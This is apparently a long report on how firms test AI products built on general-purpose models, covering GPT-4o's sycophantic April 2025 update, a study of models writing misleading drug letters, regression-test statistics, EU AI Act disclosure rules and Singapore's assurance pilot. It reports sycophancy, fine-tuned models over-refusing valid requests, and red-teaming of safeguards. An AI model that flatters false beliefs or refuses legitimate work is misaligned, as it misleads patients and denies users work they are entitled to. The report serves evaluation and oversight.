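The model name in a firm's software determined whether it received the sycophantic version. The name "gpt-4o" pointed to a fixed version from 2024, which did not change when ChatGPT did. According to a post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, this was the August 2024 version. Cheng, a researcher who used the GPT-4o API to test for sycophancy, told VentureBeat that the API served a version from late 2024. The dates differ, but both are months before the update.

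Another name, "chatgpt-4o-latest", was an alias for whichever version ChatGPT was using. Reports conflict on whether it switched to the April update. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that developers could not yet use the new version through the API on 25 April. The Decoder reported a day later that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. Both could be right if OpenAI updated the alias slightly later than ChatGPT. Neither of OpenAI's posts settles this, so firms that used the alias may have received the sycophantic version for a few days.

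If they did, they had little notice. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI mentioned memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes to the model's responses, but not the API or the new reward signal. *OpenAI's Changelog*, which lists changes for API customers, has no entry for either day of the rollout. Willison (2025), who writes about language models, had warned in March that the alias was risky to build on because it tended to change without notice.

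### What sycophancy does in medical requests

A chatbot that praises a bad poem does little harm, but one that agrees with a patient's or clinician's false belief can be dangerous. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested this in *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), using the brand and generic names of 50 drugs, from common to rare. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen, so it makes no sense to say that one is safer than the other. The researchers asked each model to write a persuasive letter warning people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and telling them to take the generic version instead.

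Earlier work by the team had shown that the models could match the two names almost perfectly, yet they still wrote most of the letters. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters complied with 47. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters did best but refused only 21.

The researchers then told the models that they were allowed to refuse. GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models barely changed. It helped much more to also tell the models to recall how the two names were related before answering. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and gave the correct reason. Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o mini refused 31. Llama 3 8B also refused far more often, but 33 of its refusals did not explain the flaw, so they would not clear up a patient's confusion.

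A clinic could add such instructions to its product in minutes, but the more effective one depends on someone already knowing which fact the model should check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no one can write a reminder in advance for every false belief a patient might have.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples in which larger models had rejected illogical requests about drugs. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, refusals rose from 12 to 100 for GPT-4o mini and from 30 to 99 for Llama. The improvement carried over to other pairs of names, such as writers and their pseudonyms, and scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers estimated that training the Llama model cost under $10.

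The retrained models also refused some reasonable requests. Chen and colleagues tested 20, half of them based on real drug-safety recalls. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning did not cause over-refusal, but both models refused more often than their original versions. A clinic would not want an assistant that refuses a quarter of its valid requests. With only 20 cases, GPT-4o mini's true refusal rate could be from about 9% to 49%, so a clinic would need a larger test before relying on fine-tuning.

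The study used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so it does not measure the effect of the April 2025 update, but it shows that the model already tended strongly to go along with users. Not every letter was necessarily sycophantic. GPT-4o's refusals rose from none to 31 once it had permission to refuse, which suggests that the model was partly just following an instruction to write a letter. A letter written for either reason would have the same effect on a patient who believed it.

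In therapy, sycophancy can cause harm even when the model makes no factual error. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A therapist would help the patient learn that the feared outcome does not happen. A sycophantic model may instead list unlikely ways it could happen and offer reassurance, which strengthens the fear. The paper bases this argument on clinical theory rather than measurement, but a test of medical facts would miss the failure it describes.

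All five models in Chen's study date from 2023 or 2024, so we can infer little about 2026 models from their compliance rates. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified in its Model Spec how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI). But a written rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. In November 2026, OpenAI released versions of its models for healthcare that can search a dedicated index of medical sources. This should help when a model lacks a fact, but the models in Chen's study complied even though they had the facts.

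A clinic can run its own test of a 2026 model, because Chen and colleagues published their prompts and all the models' answers. The clinic should add new drugs and new wording, since the published examples may be in a newer model's training data.

### How a firm can detect a change between versions

A clinic that builds such a test can keep it as a regression test and run the same cases on every new version of the model. The number of cases matters a great deal. Suppose an assistant that drafts letters to patients accepts a false premise in 2% of cases, and an update raises this to 5%. With n separate cases for each version, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

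√( 0.02 × 0.98 / n + 0.05 × 0.95 / n )

With 100 cases per version, the clinic would expect two failures before the update and five after it. The standard error of the difference is 2.6 percentage points, so the expected 3-point difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. Statisticians usually look for about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and a test of this size would reach that threshold only about one time in five. With 500 cases per version, the clinic would expect 10 failures and then 25. The expected difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, and the test would detect it about three times in four. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the clinic would need about 780 cases per version.

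The clinic can do better by running the same cases on both versions and checking which results changed. Suppose three of 100 cases fail only after the update and none improve. If the update had made no real difference, each changed case would be as likely to improve as to get worse, so all three would get worse one time in eight. With 500 cases, the clinic might see 15 new failures and no improvements, which would happen by chance about one time in 33,000. Real results are messier because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Running the old version twice shows how much of the change is ordinary variation.

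A large test still finds only the faults that its cases cover. More questions about mathematics would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### What happens when a version is retired

A regression test is most useful if the firm decides when the model changes. OpenAI makes this possible by offering fixed versions, often with a date in the name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A firm that uses one can test the next version before switching to it, but goes without any improvements until it switches. OpenAI still maintains an alias, now called "chat-latest", that points to the newest ChatGPT model, but recommends other models for finished products.

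A developer may change the software around a model without changing the model's name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. After a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March, it had told customers they did not need to do anything. A firm that wants to catch such changes should therefore run its regression test on a schedule as well as before each switch to a new model.

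OpenAI eventually shuts down fixed versions too. It withdrew the "chatgpt-4o-latest" alias from the API in February 2026, after about three months' notice by email (VentureBeat). GPT-4o left ChatGPT in the same month, but OpenAI let business customers keep it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular purposes. The fixed versions remained in the API, but on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last two fixed versions of the main GPT-4o model on 14 January 2027.

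That is three months' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. Its announcement doesn't explain the shorter period. Customers of its hosted Whisper service have the full six months, until 26 February 2027.

The deadline is harder to meet for a firm that has fine-tuned its model, because OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions along with the base model. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. The firm may not be able to repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service and will accept no new jobs from 6 January. OpenAI is also closing its platform for building and running evaluations, so a firm that kept its regression test there has to move it to other software.

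OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before they switch. A firm that still uses GPT-4o has until the shutdown to do this. It should save the old model's answers as well as the scores, because it cannot run any further tests on GPT-4o afterwards.

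## What European law makes model developers tell the firms that build on them

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it decided for itself how much to tell the firms that used the model. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, limits that freedom by requiring most developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to give certain information to the firms that build on it. Most of that information covers what the model is for and how to connect it to other software, with very little about how the developer tested it.

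### Who has duties under the Act

Under the Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. The model developer is the provider of the general-purpose model. A downstream developer is a "downstream provider" in relation to that model and the provider of the product it builds. The Act, like this report, calls the organisation that uses the product a "deployer". *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides downstream developers into firms that fine-tune a model and firms that integrate it into a product.

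Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties, and providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have more. For products, the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and education. A company can provide both models and products, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and ChatGPT.

A developer must give information to firms that intend to integrate its model into a system, but not to deployers that buy the finished product. A hospital that buys such a product therefore has to rely on what the product's maker passes on.

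### What the developer must tell customers and regulators

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text, including the July 2026 amendments. Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give downstream developers enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own legal duties. Read broadly, this could include test results, but the minimum the Act sets in Annex XII is much narrower.

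The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists eleven elements. Eight belong to a general description of the model:

- the tasks it is meant for and the kinds of system that can contain it
- the acceptable use policy
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how it works with outside hardware or software
- the relevant software versions
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the type and format of its inputs and outputs
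- its licence

The other three cover the tools and instructions for integrating the model, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the data used for training, testing and validation. Only the item on data relates to evaluation design. The developer must describe the type and source of its test data and how it prepared that data, but need not say what the tests measured, how it scored them or how well the model did.

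Regulators can ask for far more. Their list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of *Annex XI*, includes the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the developer designed the model to optimise for, how it selected the data and how it checked them for bias. Article 53 also requires this documentation to cover the testing process and results. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including the criteria, metrics and method for finding limitations. This is most of what a downstream developer would need to judge or repeat a test, but the Act reserves it for the authorities.

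### Who sees which part of the documentation form

In July 2025, independent experts completed a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that shows who should receive each item of information. Developers that sign the code give the firms that build on their models the items marked for them, without waiting for a request. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, must request its items and give a reason. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office.

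| Information | Downstream developers | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, use policy, any earlier model it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware, software and methods for integration | Yes | No | No |
| Number of parameters | Range | Figure | Range |
| Type and broad source of data, and how the developer processed them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | No | Yes | Yes |
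| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for bias and unsuitable sources | No | Yes | Yes |
| What training optimises for, and why | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used in training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test results, scoring rules and pass marks | No field | No field | No field |

Despite the last row, regulators may still see test results. The code covers evaluations of systemic-risk models in a separate chapter on safety and security. For other models, Article 53 requires the developer to document the results, although the Form has no place for them.

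Downstream developers cannot see the rows of the Form that cover several of the early choices that later caused trouble for customers. If the Form had applied to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI would have described its new reward, based on thumbs-up ratings, in the row on what training optimises for, which only regulators could have read. If the Kyiv firm sold its legal assistant in the EU, it would not learn from the Form whether the developer had trained the model on much Ukrainian text. Nor would a recruitment firm learn how the developer had checked the data for bias.

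Some of the information customers receive is valuable. If a model is a modified version of one already on the market, the developer must name the original. That could help a customer avoid using two products with the same weaknesses, such as the Google and Writer models that gave nearly identical wrong answers. The developer must also list any extra materials it makes available, such as evaluation code (the Form's example), but it does not have to provide any.

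Signatories also promise to supply additional information within 14 days of a request, except in exceptional circumstances, if a downstream developer needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Such requests are probably the best way the code offers to get information about evaluation design. The Kyiv firm could ask for error rates on Ukrainian legal text, and a school could ask how often the model still refuses harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model developer can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the chapter has no procedure for settling disputes over what the customer needs.

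Many customers of open models have no right to this documentation. Article 53 exempts a developer from preparing either set if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that downloads such an open model can test it as much as it likes, but it cannot learn from testing how the developer chose the training data.

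### Agreements with suppliers of high-risk systems

The Act requires closer cooperation when the product is high-risk. Under Article 25(4), the maker of the product and each supplier of a model, tool or service inside it must sign a written agreement. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open source.

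The agreement could include test cases, scoring rules or a shared regression test. The Act leaves that choice to the parties, guided by the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which would help small firms with little power to negotiate with a large developer.

Supply chains can also make it hard to find the right party to sign a contract with. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a product built on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI. The product's maker has a contract with Microsoft, but Microsoft may not have full information about OpenAI's model. The same problem arises when a firm rents a model through a cloud company. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, add suppliers while they run. An agent may consult a search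 engine whose owner does not know that the search engine has become part of a high-risk system, and it is hard to see how the two companies would sign a contract beforehand.

Schnurr also describes an AI financial adviser with separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk. Each agent might use a different model, and the combination could behave in ways that no single model does. The firm would then have to test the agents together, even if every supplier had provided complete test results.

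### When a firm takes on a provider's duties

One way a firm can become a provider itself is by modifying someone else's model. Under the code of practice, a firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of the modified version, but its documentation duties cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for the computing power used in fine-tuning, at one-third of what was used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so a clinic that fine-tunes a model on appointment letters would not become a model provider, even if the fine-tuning stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

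A firm also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants would probably be changing its purpose in this way, even if the model's weights stay the same.

The original provider then has to help. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25(2) has stated that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes" and access for testing and validation. This help is more useful to an evaluation designer than anything in Annex XII, because a list of known failures shows which cases to include and access lets the firm run them.

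But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement is easy to write. OpenAI already advised customers against using Whisper in high-risk domains, and firms built medical products on it anyway. A similar warning about a chatbot could leave an employer with all the duties of a provider and no right to the developer's help.

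### A recruitment tool and the employer that planned to use it

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an assessment of a recruitment tool before a municipality began using it. The tool's vendor was the provider and the municipality was the deployer. The researchers diagrammed each step in the tool, showing what information went in, what came out and who was responsible. They did the same for the municipality's hiring process, then combined the two.

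The tool's chatbot asks candidates questions and records their answers. A separate part of the software translates each answer and scores it, using either fixed rules or a model fine-tuned for that type of question. The total is a weighted sum of these scores, and recruiters receive a ranked list of candidates. Sometimes outside human assessors score the answers instead.

The vendor's documents mainly covered the accuracy and fairness of the scoring models. The vendor tested its most-used set of models and detected no bias by gender or ethnicity. The design made this result plausible, because each model received one translated answer at a time, with few clues about the candidate's background.

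The human assessors, however, read the whole interview and could pick up many more clues. The vendor's tests and risk management did not fully cover them. To take an invented example, suppose the models pass 40% of men and 40% of women, while the human assessors pass 40% of men but only 20% of women. If the assessors handle a quarter of the interviews, the overall pass rate for women is

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%

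compared with 40% for men. A test of the models alone would still find no difference. The recruiters could not check for this themselves, because their screen did not show whether a person or a model had produced a score.

The documents also did not fully address automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought. The vendor said its tool only supported recruiters, who made the decisions. But recruiters could not edit the scores or the ranking, so disagreeing with the tool took much more work than accepting its list.

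Other risks appeared only in the municipality's own process. When it hired in large numbers, recruiters watched videos that candidates had recorded, noted their attributes and then matched them to suitable vacancies. The tool had no matching step. The manager with the vacancy took part only at the start and the end, so everyone relied heavily on the records in between. Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of adding the tool:

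| Use of the tool | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Filter applicants first, then discard the scores | Recruiters may not look closely at borderline rejections |
| Show scores alongside the recruiters' own assessments | No rule says what to do when the two disagree |
| Replace the video interviews and produce the shortlist | Recruiters choose from a list without the context they used to have |

The vendor could not have measured these risks by testing its models, because the risks depended on which option the municipality chose. But it could have warned customers about them and let recruiters change the scores. The municipality could not have known about the human assessors unless the vendor told it.

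This is one case, and confidentiality prevented the researchers from citing the vendor's documents directly. Their diagrams show where bias could enter but don't establish that it did. Brännström co-owns the firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, so he has an interest in the method's success. Three months later, the municipality reported that it had added checkpoints and documentation to its hiring process, but nobody had measured whether hiring had become fairer.

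The paper does not say whether the scoring models came from a general-purpose model. If they did, the vendor would have been entitled to the information in Annex XII, but none of it would have revealed the hidden human scoring or the missing rule for disagreements.

### What applies in late 2026

The duties in Article 53 already apply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act, but they have not promised to answer customers' requests within 14 days.

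The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late setting up of national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Article 25 is among the high-risk rules, so the written agreements and the duty to disclose failure modes should also apply only from these dates. Until then, a recruitment vendor that wants a developer's test cases has to negotiate for them.

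### Whether developers should disclose more

The case for wider disclosure is that a firm cannot manage risks it does not know about. Schnurr calls information from suppliers vital for the makers of high-risk systems to comply with the Act and reduce risk. Developers already have to document their tests for regulators, so sending customers a summary would take little extra work and could save many of them from running the same tests separately.

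Schnurr also gives reasons to limit these duties. Suppliers may have to reveal trade secrets, and they do not yet know how much help the Act will oblige them to give. If the duties look excessive or uncertain, some may refuse to supply high-risk products at all, including medical ones that could do a lot of good. A supplier that cannot tell which customers are high-risk might also have to treat them all as high-risk, which would defeat the purpose of a law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would bear some of these burdens, though he wrote it in a personal capacity.

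The worry about trade secrets is much more justified for training methods than for test results. A competitor could copy a way of selecting data, but would gain little from learning that a model often makes mistakes in Ukrainian. The code already requires anyone who receives information from the Form to keep it confidential. The worry about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, which is a good reason for the AI Office to publish its model contract terms well before December 2027.

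Some test details, such as prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, could also help people misuse the model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to leave details such as security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors or other suitable bodies can see them. The same approach would work for customers. A developer could publish how often the safeguards fail and give the prompts only to firms that need them.

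Barrett and colleagues wrote their guidance at the University of California, Berkeley, to build on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Both documents are voluntary. Under the Berkeley guidance, developers should report risk factors to downstream developers and take on any task for which they have substantially more information or ability than others in the supply chain. They should also record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did, and publish much of their documentation. In the EU's Form, by contrast, the reasons for key training choices go only to regulators. An American developer that followed the Berkeley guidance in full could therefore tell its customers more than European law requires, but customers could not use the guidance to compel a developer that ignored it.

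## Singapore's pilot that paired deployers with specialist testers

European law mostly leaves companies to negotiate over test design. Singapore instead tried bringing them together in the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, in which specialist testing firms examined products that other organisations had built on general-purpose models. The pilot aimed to shape future testing standards and help a market for independent testers grow, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (MDDI, 2025).

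### Who took part and on what terms

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised the pilot. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 deployers worked with 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. The products covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for staff and five for customers or the public. Five of the deployers were actually vendors that had built a product for business customers.

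The pilot had five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model, which also handles images or sound.
- It had to be in use or intended for use, which excluded experimental prototypes.
- The exercise had to consist of technical tests, not checks on whether the deployer followed procedures.
- The testers had to examine the application and not only the underlying model.
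- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

The organisers wanted to know how each pair chose its risks, designed its tests and dealt with problems, but they did not ask to see the results. Not asking for results probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, though it also meant that the organisers could not check what the testers found.

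### A hospital tool that summarises colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital built a tool on a fine-tuned version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The tool reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up under US guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) lists the main risks as factual errors and recommendations that depart from the guidelines.

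The hospital also doubted the off-the-shelf metric it had been using to score the summaries. Such metrics may give every fact equal weight. A summary with seven of the eight facts right would then score 87.5%, even if the error was in the number of polyps and changed the patient's care.

SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the tool on about 100 anonymised reports from past patients. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendation for each report. The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the tool listed the facts in a fixed format, and SoftServe checked the answers with Python scripts rather than a language model. The scripts compared the facts the tool listed with the experts' answers, then applied the guidelines to those listed facts to check whether the tool's recommendation followed from them.

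The scores are confidential, but SoftServe found that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that the guidelines call for an early repeat examination if a patient has many polyps or one large polyp. If a patient has both, the tool can miscount the polyps and still recommend the right date. The same miscount would produce the wrong date for a patient with many small polyps. A test of final recommendations could miss this fault if it included few patients like the second.

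SoftServe also found that its test scripts did not cover some unusual cases. The case study concludes that extracting facts one at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight together. This finding is doubtful because the study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the standard for judging the others, so they would have scored higher by definition.

The case study records only one change to the tool, the new output format. SoftServe suggested that the tool also quote the source text for each fact and reject facts it had low confidence in. SoftServe considered 100 reports too few to capture the variety of real ones, and mentioned 1,000 as a target. If the tool made no errors on 100 random reports, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 3%, by the same calculation as for Nabla's 187 clips. With 1,000 reports, the limit would be about 0.3%.

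### Testing a bank's emails and a money-laundering assistant

Standard Chartered's tool drafts emails to wealthy clients from their financial data and the bank's market views, and a relationship manager reviews each draft. The bank worried about false statements, missing information and breaches of its own rules, such as promising a return. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), the bank gave its tester, PwC, 20 invented customer profiles with two draft emails for each. Together they created more, including unusual cases.

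The bank also shared its system prompts, and PwC turned the instructions in them into a checklist. A second language model then judged whether each draft met each item. Human experts scored a subset of the drafts on the same measures to check the model's judgments. This method is quick to adapt to a new product, but it tests only whether the tool follows its instructions, so it would not show that the bank had left out an important rule.

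To measure consistency, the bank ran its tool several times on the same inputs, and PwC converted each draft into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. For two vectors a and b, the similarity is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score means that the drafts are broadly alike. Two emails that differ only in a client's expected return could still score close to 1, so the bank needed the separate check on facts.

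PwC spent about 520 hours on the work and the bank about 100. Using the models cost a few hundred dollars. Risk reviews and contract negotiations also took considerable time before testing started. The findings remain confidential, and the case study does not describe any resulting change to the tool.

Tookitaki, which sells software for detecting money laundering, had no real client data to give its tester, Resaro. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes how the two companies tested an assistant that summarises suspicious-activity alerts and answers investigators' questions. Resaro prepared 400 synthetic alerts, 100 of them in Mandarin and another 100 with deliberate faults such as missing values or negative ages. It also wrote 300 questions, including requests the assistant should refuse, such as those for another customer's personal data.

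A language model extracted the facts from each summary, and ordinary code compared them with the known facts. Resaro used two measures:

precision = correct facts in the summary / all facts in the summary

recall = correct facts in the summary / all facts it should contain

If an alert contains ten important facts and the summary gives eight facts, seven of them correct, precision is 7/8 (87.5%) and recall is 7/10 (70%). Invented facts lower precision, while omissions lower recall. A tester that reported only precision could give a high score to a summary that left out most of the case.

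Resaro's case study, *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, gives no scores. In it, Resaro says the tests helped to catch hallucinations, and Tookitaki's founder says they improved the product's resilience, but neither names a specific repair. The clearest lessons were practical. Resaro had to write custom code to read the assistant's answers because their structure varied, and it recommended that developers build detailed logging into a product from the start.

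### How well the evidence supports the pilot's lessons

The organisers drew four recommendations from watching the 17 pairs work: choose risks that matter for the particular use, expect to create test data, test inside the application, and be careful when using language models as judges. No comparison group tested similar products in another way, so the pilot cannot show that following this advice helps testers find more faults. The participants also volunteered, so they may have been more careful than the average deployer. Changi Airport's chatbot had two testers, but one simulated ordinary users while the other tried to provoke unsafe answers, so their work could not show whether two testers would reach the same verdict.

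The evidence on which risks to test is mainly a count of what participants decided. Inaccuracy was a concern for 15 of the 17 applications, while unsafe content and breaches of use-specific rules were each a concern for nine. Some deployers narrowed down a long list of risks. Others started with what would matter most to their users, which was often quicker but could require them to justify their choices later. The case for involving experts is stronger, because the AI Verify Foundation gives examples of measures that non-experts could misread. "Faithfulness", for instance, may mean that a source supports a statement or only that the source does not contradict it. If a hospital leaflet does not mention alcohol, a chatbot's invented advice about alcohol fails the first test but passes the second.

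Thirteen of the 17 pairs reported difficulty finding or creating relevant test data. Most pairs used a few hundred test cases. Ten simulated unusual situations, and seven used red teaming. Synthetic cases are useful when real records are confidential, but they can be unrealistic. AIDX, which tested a public health chatbot, found that invented attacks often did not resemble what real users would type (AI Verify Foundation, *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant*, 2025).

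Rare faults need far more cases than even a specialist may expect. In the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts can catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure is actually

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. This strengthens his argument for aiming tests at likely weak points instead of generating prompts blindly.

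The best evidence for testing inside an application comes from the hospital, where comparing the intermediate facts exposed errors that were not visible in the final recommendation. This is only one case, but the same reasoning applies to any product in which one step depends on another. Testers need access to each step, and four pairs said they lacked detailed enough records of what happened inside the application.

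Thirteen or fourteen of the pairs (the main report gives both figures) used language models as judges, because human experts cannot read thousands of answers and simple word-matching cannot assess tone or completeness. The main report does not include how often the judges agreed with people, so although it shows that the method was widely used, it does not show how accurate it was.

A judge's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good answers. It flags 18 bad answers and 49 good ones. The apparent failure rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged answers are good. If experts check samples of both the flagged and unflagged answers, they can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the failure rate.

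PwC also warns that a judge may be biased if it belongs to the same model family as the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own tests. Kim and colleagues did find such bias in their study of shared errors, so a deployer should not rely on PwC's experience alone.

An average score can hide serious failures even if the judge is perfect. AIDX scored the health chatbot from 1, for fully complying with an inappropriate request, to 5, for refusing and redirecting the user safely. It warned that an average of 4.9 could still conceal critical risks. If 12 of 500 equally weighted answers scored 1 and the rest scored 5, the average would still be 4.9. A count of the worst answers would be more useful to the deployer than the average.

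### What the testers could not learn without the model developers

The pilot paired deployers with outside testers but left out the companies that had made the early design choices. Its participant list includes no developer of a leading general-purpose model. Hewlett Packard Enterprise gave the FinMate team free use of an Nvidia model, but the case study mentions no role for Nvidia in designing the tests.

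SoftServe could tell that the hospital's tool had extracted a fact wrongly, but not whether Anthropic's training choices had contributed. It suspected the hospital had fitted its prompt too closely to particular examples, but said this needed further investigation. Anthropic might have known of similar errors from its own tests, or been able to say whether a planned update would affect them. The main report describes no arrangement for telling model developers about faults, so a developer might not hear about a weakness even if several deployers found it in the same model.

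Model developers could not have filled every gap, however. PwC also tested an internal chatbot that UOB, a Singaporean bank, had built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone can download that model, but confidentiality kept PwC from using the chatbot's exact prompts or the bank's own validated questions and answers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025). PwC had to create substitutes from public documents and use a separate copy of the chatbot, and it warned that the results were only a proxy for the real chatbot's performance. Standard Chartered had given PwC its system prompts, so a deployer's willingness to share also makes a large difference.

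Resaro's experience supports the decision to test whole applications. The company found that the same model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on the prompt structure and subject. Resaro published no figures for this, but if it is right, a deployer cannot conclude from a developer's good test results that its own product is safe.

### From the pilot to the Starter Kit

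IMDA drew on the pilot to write voluntary testing guidelines called the Starter Kit. The AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next* lists the four risks the draft covered: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The Straits Times reported that IMDA opened the draft to public consultation until 25 June 2025.

More than 60 companies responded, and in January 2026 IMDA published version 1.0 of its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. It added a fifth risk, bias in decision making. A deployer can test for this by comparing outcomes between groups, or by changing one detail about a person, such as gender, and checking whether the decision changes.

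The kit advises deployers to test the complete application's output first and, if the results are disappointing, to test components such as the filters, retrieval system and system prompt to find the cause. The hospital's experience suggests that a high-stakes product needs component tests even when the output looks good.

IMDA does not set a universal pass mark, because a diagnostic tool must be more accurate than a general enquiry service. This is sensible, but small firms must then decide how many errors are acceptable. The kit recommends public benchmarks for some common needs, though in January 2026 IMDA was still developing the benchmarks for Singapore's law and general facts. It recommends none for bias or data leakage because these depend too heavily on the product.

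The AI Verify Foundation is adding the tests from its *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* to Moonshot, its free testing software. An example in the kit uses GPT-4o to judge whether an application discloses sensitive data, then grades the application from A to E. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, so a firm that relies on it will need a new judge, which may be stricter or more lenient. The firm should run both judges on the same saved answers before it compares new grades with old ones.

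### The successor programme

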